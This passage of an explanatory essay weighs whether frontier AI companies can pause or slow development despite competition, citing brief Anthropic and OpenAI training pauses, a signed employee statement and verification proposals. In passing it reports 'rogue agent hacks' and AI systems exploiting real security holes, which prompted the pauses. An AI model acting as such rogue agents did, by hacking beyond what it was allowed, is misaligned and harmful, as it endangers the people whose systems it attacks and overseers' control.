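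These pauses are evidence that companies can stop briefly despite competition. In Greenblatt's version of the two-team model, a two-week delay would reduce a company's chance of winning from 50 to about 42 per cent if its rival carried on, but would leave it at 50 per cent if the rival paused for just as long. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training that summer, so perhaps neither lost much ground to the other. OpenAI's case also suggests that a company can keep a promise to pause, at least for a short time.

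The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay. Both companies had commercial reasons to fix the faults they had found in their own systems, and Anthropic resumed most of its training within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observes that the two seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing.

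Many people inside the companies want the same thing. "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi reproduces the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By one count, the signatories included about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the statement.

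Greenblatt and Davidson could reasonably count this as evidence for their view, since powerful people noticed a danger to themselves and looked for a way out. Kulveit could answer that even the head of a leading AI company seems unable to make it stop. The statement can't settle the disagreement, because signing it required very little of the companies and they continued to compete. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". Leaders like him were still urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

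The American government has given much the same reason as the companies for not slowing down. The Trump administration has argued that international AI governance would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, though The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* suggests that this position may be softening as AI systems find and exploit real security holes. A president who ordered a long slowdown could also quickly make many voters poorer, since roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

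In August, the think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Doing so would test the companies' and the government's explanation that they are holding back because they can't trust their rivals. If that is the only reason, they should be willing to pay for ways to check on those rivals.
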